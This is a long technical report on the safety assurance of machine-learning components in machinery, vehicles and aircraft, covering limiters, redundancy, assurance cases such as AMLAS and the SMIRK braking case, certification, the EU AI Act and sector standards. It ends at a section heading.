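A fixed speed limit of 1.6 m/s is safe with an obstacle one metre away. If the limiter applies it everywhere, the robot is held to 1.6 m/s even in empty aisles, and a few lines of ordinary code could drive it just as well.

The limit can instead vary with the situation. With five metres of free space, the same formula allows 4.1 m/s. TR 5469 refers to *barrier functions*, a method from control theory that defines a set of safe states which the machine can't leave under the permitted control signals. The controller operates freely well inside the set, and the limiter restricts its commands near the edge. Engineers can also use the edge as a trigger for switching to a conventional controller.

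This answers the objection in principle, but such sets are typically conservative, so the machine still loses some performance. The guarantee also holds only if the engineers have modelled the machine's motion correctly and the limiter receives the correct distance d. If d comes from the depth network, a glass door can give the controller and the limiter the same wrong distance. The engineers would need a separate, conventional distance sensor. That sensor and the limiter would then be the safety function, and the AI would move to usage level C, where it needs much less evidence.

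Robot makers have good reason to accept this. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that AI-based controllers can run industrial robots safely. Most manufacturing robots follow fixed programs and can't adjust when the material varies or production requirements change, which leads to costly downtime. An AI controller kept within safe limits could adjust to these changes without people's safety depending on it.

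Limiters help much less with perception, because engineers can set a maximum speed but have no equivalent limit for an answer such as "nobody is near the blade".

### Redundant models and shared failures

The remaining architecture uses several models and combines their outputs, for instance by voting. How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether the models fail on the same inputs.

A machine might use three networks, each of which misses a person in 1% of approaches, and stop if any of them detects one. If the misses are independent, all three networks miss the same person once in a million approaches. If a tenth of each network's misses have a cause that all three share, they fail together once in a thousand approaches. Adding more networks with the same weakness would not improve this figure. A majority vote would miss people more often, in about 0.03% of approaches if the misses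 are independent and 0.12% if a tenth are shared.

Under clause 10.2.4, developers can reduce shared failures through diversity in teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors or types of AI. These measures are unlikely to be equally effective. If two teams use the same camera, both their systems will miss a worker hidden by a smear on the lens, but the smear would not affect a radar. The adversarial examples that fool several architectures are direct evidence of shared weaknesses.

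Proving independence is as hard as proving a low failure rate. The earlier calculation allowed the blade machine's network to miss at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ of approaches, which takes 50 million test approaches to show. Two independent networks could meet the same limit if each missed at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, and about 12,000 test approaches would be enough to show this for each. But measuring how often both miss the same person would again take 50 million approaches. The clause suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure, but this can work only for causes that somebody has put into the simulator.

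The November 2022 draft was more cautious about redundancy than the published report. In Egawa and Mariani's slides, voting is for cases in which engineers have neither a backup nor known safe limits, and it comes with a "safety reserve". The report lets engineers combine the three architectures or choose between them, with a note that "one of them is sufficient". The draft's rule is better because networks easily fail together.

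### Assurance cases and the AMLAS method

None of this evidence is enough alone, so developers combine it in an assurance case. The case makes a main claim, such as "the blade stops in time whenever a person comes near". Narrower claims about the camera, the network and the brake support the main claim, and test reports and records support the narrower ones.

The University of York developed a method for the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It is called *AMLAS*, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and it has six stages:

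1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements on its performance and robustness.
3. Specify and collect the data, in separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that have not influenced the training in any way.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

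AMLAS supplies a template for the argument that ends each stage, and the full process involves 34 documents, data sets and other items. AMLAS starts from the system's requirements rather than the available methods, so it avoids one weakness of the procedure in TR 5469, but it does not supply the thresholds.

Other researchers have adapted the method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws on studies that include AgileAMLAS, a version for agile development.

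### SMIRK, a complete published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake and published the software, the data and all 34 items. They believe this is the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its creators.

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training images, and the car brakes only if it does. The conditions are deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright.

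The team set numerical limits and tested the network on three simulated people who did not appear in the training images: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
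| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row can't reach 100%, because some of the images contain no pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The requirement as written allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss. The table of results uses a limit of 3% instead, and the system passes only under that limit.

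The 93% threshold comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed it with a feasibility study and system tests, which show that SMIRK can reach 93%. They don't show that this is safe, because nothing connects the figure to an acceptable rate of accidents.

#### What the anomaly detector did

SMIRK needs the anomaly detector because the network alone produces too many false detections. The detector is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

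On the verification images, it removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 m, including every one caused by a pyramid or a cube. It also rejected 2,762 correct pedestrian detections, all within 50 m, where braking is most urgent.

In the breakdown by type of pedestrian, the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762. SMIRK missed the worker in 0.08% of images without the anomaly detector and in 3.8% with it. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector was correct to treat the worker as unfamiliar, even though the worker was a pedestrian SMIRK should have detected. Borg and colleagues discuss children as the most difficult group and don't comment on the worker.

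SMIRK's developers accept the extra misses because of their hazard analysis. If SMIRK fails to detect someone, the driver can still brake, but the driver can do nothing about sudden, unnecessary braking. For the blade machine, a missed detection is worse, because someone may lose a hand, while an unnecessary stop wastes a few seconds. Its developers should use the same anomaly detector in the opposite way, so that an unfamiliar image stops the blade.

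#### Robustness and coverage

SMIRK's robustness requirements contain no numbers. The network must identify pedestrians regardless of their pose, size and appearance, and the team checked this by comparing results across groups such as men, women, children and runners. They did not consider deliberate attacks, which the automotive standard they followed excludes.

The network did worst on partly hidden pedestrians. It found 84% of them, and 78% remained after the anomaly detector. Images of such pedestrians make up only about 0.5% of the total, so they hardly affect the averages in the table. The team recorded the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour, which AMLAS requires, but still counted the robustness requirements as met.

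For tests of the whole system, six attributes with three to six values each gave 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios, which are too few for the complete pair-wise coverage they describe, because six types of pedestrian and five walking directions already form 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. In the published list, only the woman in business clothes walks straight towards the car. No scenario has a child doing so, although a child could.

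SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a person ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had barely slowed down when it hit them at 16 m/s (58 km/h). Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid a collision. An assessor who read only the network's results would not know about either collision.

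#### The simulator

All of SMIRK's images come from the simulator, where little varies except the clouds. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. Under clause 9.4.2 of TR 5469, developers who rely on simulation have to show that the tools suit the purpose, can reveal faults, work correctly and match reality. Matching reality is not an issue for SMIRK because it will only ever run in the simulator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

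Their safety case took a two-year project, even though it covered only one braking system in almost ideal conditions. It is also much more open than a commercial one, so anyone can find the gaps involving the worker, the 3% and the missing child. A company's safety case may contain similar gaps that only its assessor could notice.

### How practitioners decide whether to believe a case

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had written or assessed assurance cases for real systems in several industries. The interviewees most often relied on review by colleagues, checklists and a search for *defeaters*. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or its evidence, such as "the training images contain no construction workers". The developers must answer it with further argument or evidence.

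Searching for defeaters counters the tendency to look only for supporting evidence. Practitioners disagree about whether answering a defeater should increase confidence in the argument. Some think it only restores the earlier level of confidence, while others think confidence should end up higher because someone looked for a problem and dealt with it.

The interviewees preferred such qualitative methods and were wary of those that calculate a confidence score. Some scoring methods assign a probability to each piece of evidence and combine these into a probability for the top claim. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the six AMLAS stages and treats them as independent, the result is 74%. Splitting the same argument into more steps would lower the result further, although the system would be no less safe. Diemert and colleagues also report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published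 examples of such calculations and mostly failed or got implausible results.

The 19 interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, and the questions were not specifically about machine learning. Still, the result suggests that a safe radius or a robust accuracy is more likely to convince an assessor when it addresses a particular doubt than when it is presented as a single robustness score.

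### Certified products and processes

At least one learned safety function has a SIL certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people in a danger zone and stops the machine within milliseconds. The sensor is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and the company calls it the first camera sensor of its kind with such a certificate. It is very similar to the blade machine's detector, but SIL 1 is one level below the SIL 2 that the blade machine needs.

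As with the blade machine, the level's requirements depend on how often people approach. If they come less than once a year, the function may fail on up to one approach in ten, and 30 successful test approaches are enough to show this statistically. If they come ten times an hour and nothing else protects them, it may fail on only one approach in a million. A buyer therefore has to know the conditions of use on which a certificate is based, as well as the level. The buyer also cannot tell from a SIL which robustness tests the network passed or how the assessor set the pass mark.

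Other certificates cover how a company works. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, for the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese car maker Dongfeng. This is good evidence that the centre has procedures for building AI safely, but it doesn't show that any particular network recognises pedestrians.

TÜV SÜD offers a voluntary test mark for low-risk AI that performs no safety function and that the law does not require to be tested. Its first uses include energy-saving software for controlling sliding doors, and driverless transport vehicles in warehouses. A customer could easily mistake the mark on a warehouse robot for evidence about the robot's protective stop, which needs a SIL or an equivalent grade.

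The inspection companies are still developing their criteria. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* reports that TÜV AUSTRIA began developing an audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019 and has since audited several AI systems in production. In June 2026, Juergens reported in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* that TÜV's AI Lab still had to work out how to tell whether an AI deserves trust.

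### AI that writes or checks safety software

At usage levels B1 and B2, the finished machine may contain no AI. A language model might write the code that reads the blade machine's cover switch, or generate the tests for it. The evidence then concerns the tool and the code it produced.

IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes:

- *T1* tools, such as text editors, generate nothing that becomes part of the program.
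- *T2* tools test or check the program. A faulty one can overlook an error but can't introduce one.
- *T3* tools, such as compilers, generate output that can become part of the program.

By these definitions, a language model that writes code is a T3 tool and one that reviews code is T2. For a T3 tool, developers need a description of what it does and evidence from validation or a record of use that it does this. A compiler can meet these requirements because it follows a language definition. A language model has no comparable specification, its output can differ each time for the same request, and its supplier may replace it every few months, which makes the record of use out of date.

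If such evidence is missing, developers have to control the effects of the tool's faults. The simplest way is to treat the code the model generates as a draft by an unknown programmer. Engineers read it, trace each part to a requirement, run static analysis and test every branch. These methods work because the result is ordinary code. Engineers cannot check a neural network in the safety function this way, so a B1 tool is much easier to justify than an A1 component.

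However, the checks must be independent of the model. If the model interprets the 5 mm cover limit as 50 mm and also generates the tests, they will confirm that the motor stops at 50 mm and reach 100% branch coverage. An engineer who derives the tests directly from the safety requirements would find the error. Back-to-back tests of two networks trained on the same data have the same weakness.

Developers can estimate an AI reviewer's miss rate by planting known faults in the code. If it finds 100 out of 100, its miss rate for faults of that kind is below about 3% with 95% confidence. That rate may be good enough for a second reviewer but not for the only one. Planted faults also tend to be simpler than real misunderstandings.

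Suppliers are already selling such tools. Computer & Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* presents Smart Engineer, Neuron Automation's development environment for safety functions up to SIL 3. It has T3 certification and AI support, and according to Elektroniknet's *KI gestütztes Safety-Engineering*, it is meant to shorten development considerably. In the car industry, the European project AI4SDV aims to use AI to make software development much more efficient, and Fraunhofer IESE (2026) contributes the safety engineering.

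A certificate for a development environment can't show that the assistant's suggestions suit a particular machine, so engineers still have to check the ones they accept. This limits how much time such tools can save, because the review and tests take as long as before even if a model writes a week's worth of code in an hour. A team under pressure will be tempted to let the model review and test the code too.

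## What laws and sector rules ask for

Several binding rules require AI in safety functions to be robust. But as of December 2026, none of the main rules for machinery, road vehicles and aviation specifies a robustness metric for a trained model, such as a safe radius or robust accuracy, or sets a minimum score for one. The numerical limits in these rules apply to whole products, such as how often a car or an aircraft may fail, or what a car must do when another one cuts in.

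### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Most of the technical requirements in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life.

For accuracy, the article requires the *provider* (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) to declare the level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system has to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within it and in its surroundings. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. For cybersecurity, the provider has to take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

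Providers must declare accuracy, but they pick the metric, which weakens the duty. The person detector in the earlier example missed one person in ten and still had an accuracy of 99.85%. An authority could object that recall is the relevant metric for such a detector, but the Act doesn't specify which metric is relevant.

The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", but defences against attacks usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images. A provider therefore can't maximise both, and the Act has no rule for trading one against the other.

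Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to setting a threshold. It requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. As with AIST's validation criteria, an assessor can check that the threshold was set before testing, but the Act gives little basis for judging how strict it is, beyond a general requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable. Article 15 leaves the choice of metrics for later by asking the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

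### When AI counts as a safety component

Under the EU AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. Annex III adds other uses, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used in a product solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

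The usage levels of TR 5469 roughly indicate which systems count as safety components. A network that stops a blade (level A1) is a safety component because of its purpose, while a network that sorts product photographs on an isolated computer (level D) is not. A language model that writes code for a safety function (B1) is not a component of the finished product, so this definition doesn't cover it.

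Level C is the hardest to classify. A network that schedules cleaning is meant to improve efficiency, but a bad schedule makes operators lift the cover more often. If a reliable switch stops the blade whenever the cover is lifted, the manufacturer can argue that a scheduling error endangers nobody. Good system design could therefore take an AI component out of the high-risk category, much as it reduces the evidence the component needs under TR 5469.

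### Which products the Act reaches, and when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Parliament and the Council postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The dates that matter for safety functions are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
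| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products under Annex I |

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI in the products listed in Section A of Annex I, which include lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Article 15 is not one of them. Cars and aircraft were in Section B from the start, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too. Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to the blade machine, the warehouse robot or the car with an emergency brake.

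The AI Act's requirements can still enter through sector law. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take those requirements "into account". Its rules for machinery must ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected", and the rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery wording leaves the Commission less room to weaken or omit a requirement.

Article 15 could directly cover a network that keeps lift doors from closing on people. But a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining the network counts as such a change. A manufacturer that discovers a weakness in detecting people in dark coats might hesitate to fix it, because the fix could bring the whole system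 under the new rules.

### European standards for risk management and robustness

The Act relies on *harmonised standards* to give words like "appropriate" a technical meaning. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have to disprove conformity. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, with separate entries for risk management, accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, assigned the work to their joint committee, JTC 21.

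| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

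Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date for the quality management standard. The Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) that this was the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI. It covers how a provider organises its work, so an assessor can't use it to determine how robust a network has to be.

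The standard for robustness is the furthest behind. An older list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's portal for standards, shows accuracy and robustness sharing one draft, prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) gave that number to a draft on transparency, and its list of major projects included neither accuracy nor robustness under its own title. Two entries at the German standards institute show that they returned in August as separate projects. The accuracy standard is to contain requirements as well as guidance, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set the recall that a lift door needs.

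In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for producing a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Even at the proposed four-year average, a project that started in August 2026 would finish in August 2030, two years after Article 15 starts to apply to products.

The robustness standard will probably be faster, since work on the subject began before the split. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) also describes a procedure in which the organisations can publish an AI standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry on the draft has a positive outcome. They then address the comments from the enquiry in the next version. A first standard could therefore be published with flaws that reviewers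 have already pointed out, and it would still give a presumption of conformity if the Commission cited it.

Delay also limits manufacturers' ability to assess their own products. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product in Section A can do so only if it has also applied standards covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness. Until such standards exist, these manufacturers cannot assess their own products unless the Commission adopts *common specifications*, a substitute it can write itself.

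### Why Europe did not simply adopt the ISO/IEC texts

The Commission prefers international standards, and CEN can adopt an ISO text in full. JTC 21 is doing this with the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059, as Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev* shows. JTC 21's delivery calendar also depends on the timing of supporting ISO/IEC standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

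ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, did not qualify because the Commission found that its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires. The AI Office, the Commission body responsible for the Act, had already indicated this in May 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286.

The mismatch starts with the definition of "risk". ISO's general definition is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company that applies it can end up managing risks to its own business. The AI Act, like IEC 61508, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so functional safety engineers should find the European approach easier to use than many software companies will.

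Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 24029, on robustness, and TS 22440, which is still in development, among the international committee's work, but lists neither among JTC 21's major projects. A provider that follows them gets no presumption of conformity, but can still use them to show that its methods are reasonable. The European robustness standard could also refer to them.

The cybersecurity draft may be the first to cover adversarial examples in detail. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* mentions them and states that the standard will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. These criteria could include robust accuracy, but a documented review of the defences would also fit the description.

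Setting a threshold is partly a political choice, because it determines how much risk the public has to accept. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving" safety functions

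The main law for the blade machine will be the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive. It applies from 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy on product safety law, that date comes from a correction to the original text.

The Regulation has a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers can't certify these components alone and must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such assessments. The same applies to a machine with a built-in system of this kind, but only for that system.

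It is unclear whether a network with fixed parameters is self-evolving, because its behaviour evolved from data during training but stays the same in service. On a narrow reading, the category covers only components that keep learning after delivery. TR 5469 excludes these at every usage level where they could affect safety. The strictest route in the Regulation would then apply to components that hardly anyone should build, and not to the blade machine's network. A broad reading, which includes any trained network in a safety function, fits the Regulation's purpose better because the difficulty of assessing a network comes mostly from training.

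Three design requirements apply to control systems with self-evolving behaviour:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- For software that performs safety functions, the system has to record data on its safety-related decisions, which have to remain available for one year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The first is a limiter, as the previous section uses the term, and engineers can test it. The value of the second depends on what the manufacturer records. A log of decisions doesn't show the people the network missed, and storing the images from one camera running around the clock would mean keeping more than 900 million frames a year.

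None of these requirements specifies a failure rate. In practice, the numbers come from the standards for machine control systems. IEC 62061 uses SILs, and ISO 13849-1 uses *performance levels* from a to e, where level d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2. Standards for particular machines then assign a level to each function.

ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, assigns level d to detecting people and specifies test objects. One is an upright cylinder 70 mm wide and 400 mm high, about the size of a lower leg. The cylinder is a suitable test for a laser scanner, which reacts to anything that reflects its beam. The same test would be weak evidence for a neural network trained to recognise people, because the network might detect the cylinder and miss a kneeling worker, or the reverse.

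The AI Act will add further requirements. By August 2028, the Commission has to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers won't, in principle, need separate assessments under the two laws. The first machines under the new Regulation will be on the market about 18 months before the AI requirements have to apply.

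### How the car standards divide the work

Car makers use three ISO documents for AI in safety functions. ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508 and covers hazards from malfunctions. It grades functions by *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D. At ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Like IEC 61508, it sets no such target for software.

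ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera system may work exactly as designed, but the design may not handle low sun well enough. Developers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as dangerous or harmless, then try to reduce the dangerous ones, both known and unknown. They also set an acceptance criterion and derive from it a validation target whose value they choose themselves, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of event.

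IEC 61508 would class both a programming error and a badly trained network as systematic failures. The car standards have a separate category for a network that behaves as it was trained to but doesn't perform well enough, which helps with learned components.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI, as explained in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). For a car that brakes for pedestrians, the division looks like this:

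| What goes wrong | Where developers look |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one of the network's weights | ISO 26262, as adapted by PAS 8800 |
| The network runs correctly but misses a kneeling person | ISO 21448, as extended by PAS 8800 |
| AI that optimises the engine causes a dangerous surge | PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, since ISO 21448 doesn't cover such a function |

PAS 8800 does not cover the hazard analysis, which developers carry out for the whole vehicle. It also does not use the classes and usage levels of TR 5469, although ISO describes the two documents as closely related. Its guidance corresponds to TR 5469's usage levels A1, A2 and C. Some AI needs only ISO 26262, and this case corresponds to Class I in TR 5469.

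### What PAS 8800 asks of a safety argument

PAS 8800 centres on a project-specific assurance argument for the AI parts of a vehicle. Developers start with vehicle-level safety requirements. They then use a causal model to trace how a weakness, such as a gap in the training data, leads to a wrong output and then a hazard. They use the model to derive requirements for the AI system and choose measures that reduce the risk, and they repeat this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

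The safety argument has to stay valid after the car is sold. PAS 8800 has guidance on collecting field data, re-evaluating the argument at intervals, and retraining and re-approving a model. This goes further than most machinery standards, and it suits learned components because the conditions they operate in change over time.

An August 2024 ISO draft includes an example with *assurance claim points*, which mark places in the argument where developers have to justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. One might mark the assumption that the test images represent real traffic. Claim points have much the same purpose as the defeaters that practitioners look for, but developers plan them in advance.

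PAS 8800 has clauses on the role of quantitative targets and on the design of metrics and thresholds. Its annex of typical performance metrics for machine learning is informative, so nobody has to use a particular metric. ISO says it doesn't set detailed requirements because AI has too wide a range of applications in vehicles and the state of the art changes too quickly.

### A failure rate for AI subsystems

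A new project is meant to supply some of the missing numbers. In September 2026, China's standards administration, which represents the country in ISO, approved the start of work on an international standard for AI safety in cars. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), an article from China's state radio, CRI.

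Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told CRI that a key figure for automated driving is a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. The project is to divide this figure among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

The limit of 10⁻⁴ incidents per hour is ten times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. At an average of 25 miles per hour, it means one incident every 250,000 miles. If every incident killed somebody, the car would be about 400 times as deadly as ordinary traffic in the United States. "Incident" must therefore include much milder events, and the standard will need to define the term before anyone can judge the limit.

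Distributing it is a sensible idea, and a small example shows how it could work. Suppose perception gets half of the budget, 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and the car drives at night 10% of the time. The developers could allow 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour by day and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ at night:

0.9 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁵

A team can then test for each target, although the daytime target still requires about 150,000 failure-free hours. The sum depends on the operational profile, so the same car would have a much higher failure rate for a customer who drives mostly at night.

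The developers also have to decide whether it counts as a perception failure when the camera network misses a pedestrian but the radar detects them. If it doesn't, they need evidence that the camera network and the radar don't fail together.

Even if the project succeeds, its figure will give developers a target for statistical tests but not for a safe radius or robust accuracy.

### Rules for automated driving

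China has also adopted its first mandatory safety standard for cars at automation levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the system drives under certain conditions and may ask a person to take over. At level 4, it drives without human help in designated areas. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, and its benchmark is a qualified, attentive human driver performing the same tasks.

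This benchmark is stricter than the average driver's record, since accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A manufacturer could therefore beat the national accident rate and still not meet the benchmark. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate statistics for attentive drivers.

China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers have to carry out simulations, field tests and road tests, and maintain safety processes throughout the product life cycle. If the driver of a level 3 car doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car has to bring itself to the safest possible state. Neither article mentions a metric for the AI models.

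UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is much more specific. It has applied since 2021 in countries that have adopted it, including the EU's member states. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds, and it applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a difference of 20 km/h, the limit is about 0.8 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m.

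At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system with the published safety case, only had to start braking, so it passed two tests in which it hit a pedestrian.

An assessor can check these requirements on a test track without knowing whether the car contains a neural network, so the limits stay valid when the technology changes. But a few runs with one dummy provide little evidence about how the car would respond to other people, clothes and weather. The Regulation therefore also requires an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, which its drafters planned to put to a vote in 2026, relies more on such audits and on safety cases.

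The EU has come closest to setting a failure rate. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers type approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A footnote gives the example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, a figure derived from European accident data. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

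Binding law therefore does contain a number, though only an indicative one. It would be compatible with Li's figure of one incident per 10,000 hours if at most one incident in 1,000 were fatal, and neither figure depends on how the car recognises pedestrians.

### Aviation

Aviation has the strictest targets. For large aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which in certification guidance means less than once in a billion flight hours. As in other industries, regulators don't apply this rate to software. Instead, they require more rigorous development for more critical functions, an approach they call development assurance.

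The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended this idea to *learning assurance*. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, then show that the data cover those conditions, that training was sound, that the trained model performs as required, and that it still does after being converted for the aircraft's computer. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn its work on trustworthy AI into specifications and guidance.

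The concept paper names one measure that the ISO/IEC documents on functional safety leave out. Developers should provide quantifiable bounds on the generalization error, the expected rate of wrong answers over all inputs. A simple bound of this kind adds the following margin to the error measured on n independent test inputs:

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Even if a network made no mistakes in the test, the bound would guarantee only that its error rate is at most 1.2%. The 3/n rule gives a tighter bound in that case, 0.03%, but both are far above one in a billion. EASA asks for the bound without prescribing a value. At present, a bound can support an argument for functions where a person or another system can catch the errors.

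The paper also asks developers to verify the model's stability and its robustness in adverse conditions. Again, they choose the measure and the limit.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, have jointly developed a process standard for aircraft with machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first version covers models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. Manufacturers normally use such standards because authorities accept them as a way to comply, and the equivalent standard for ordinary software came to be used almost universally for this reason.

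### Numbers or processes

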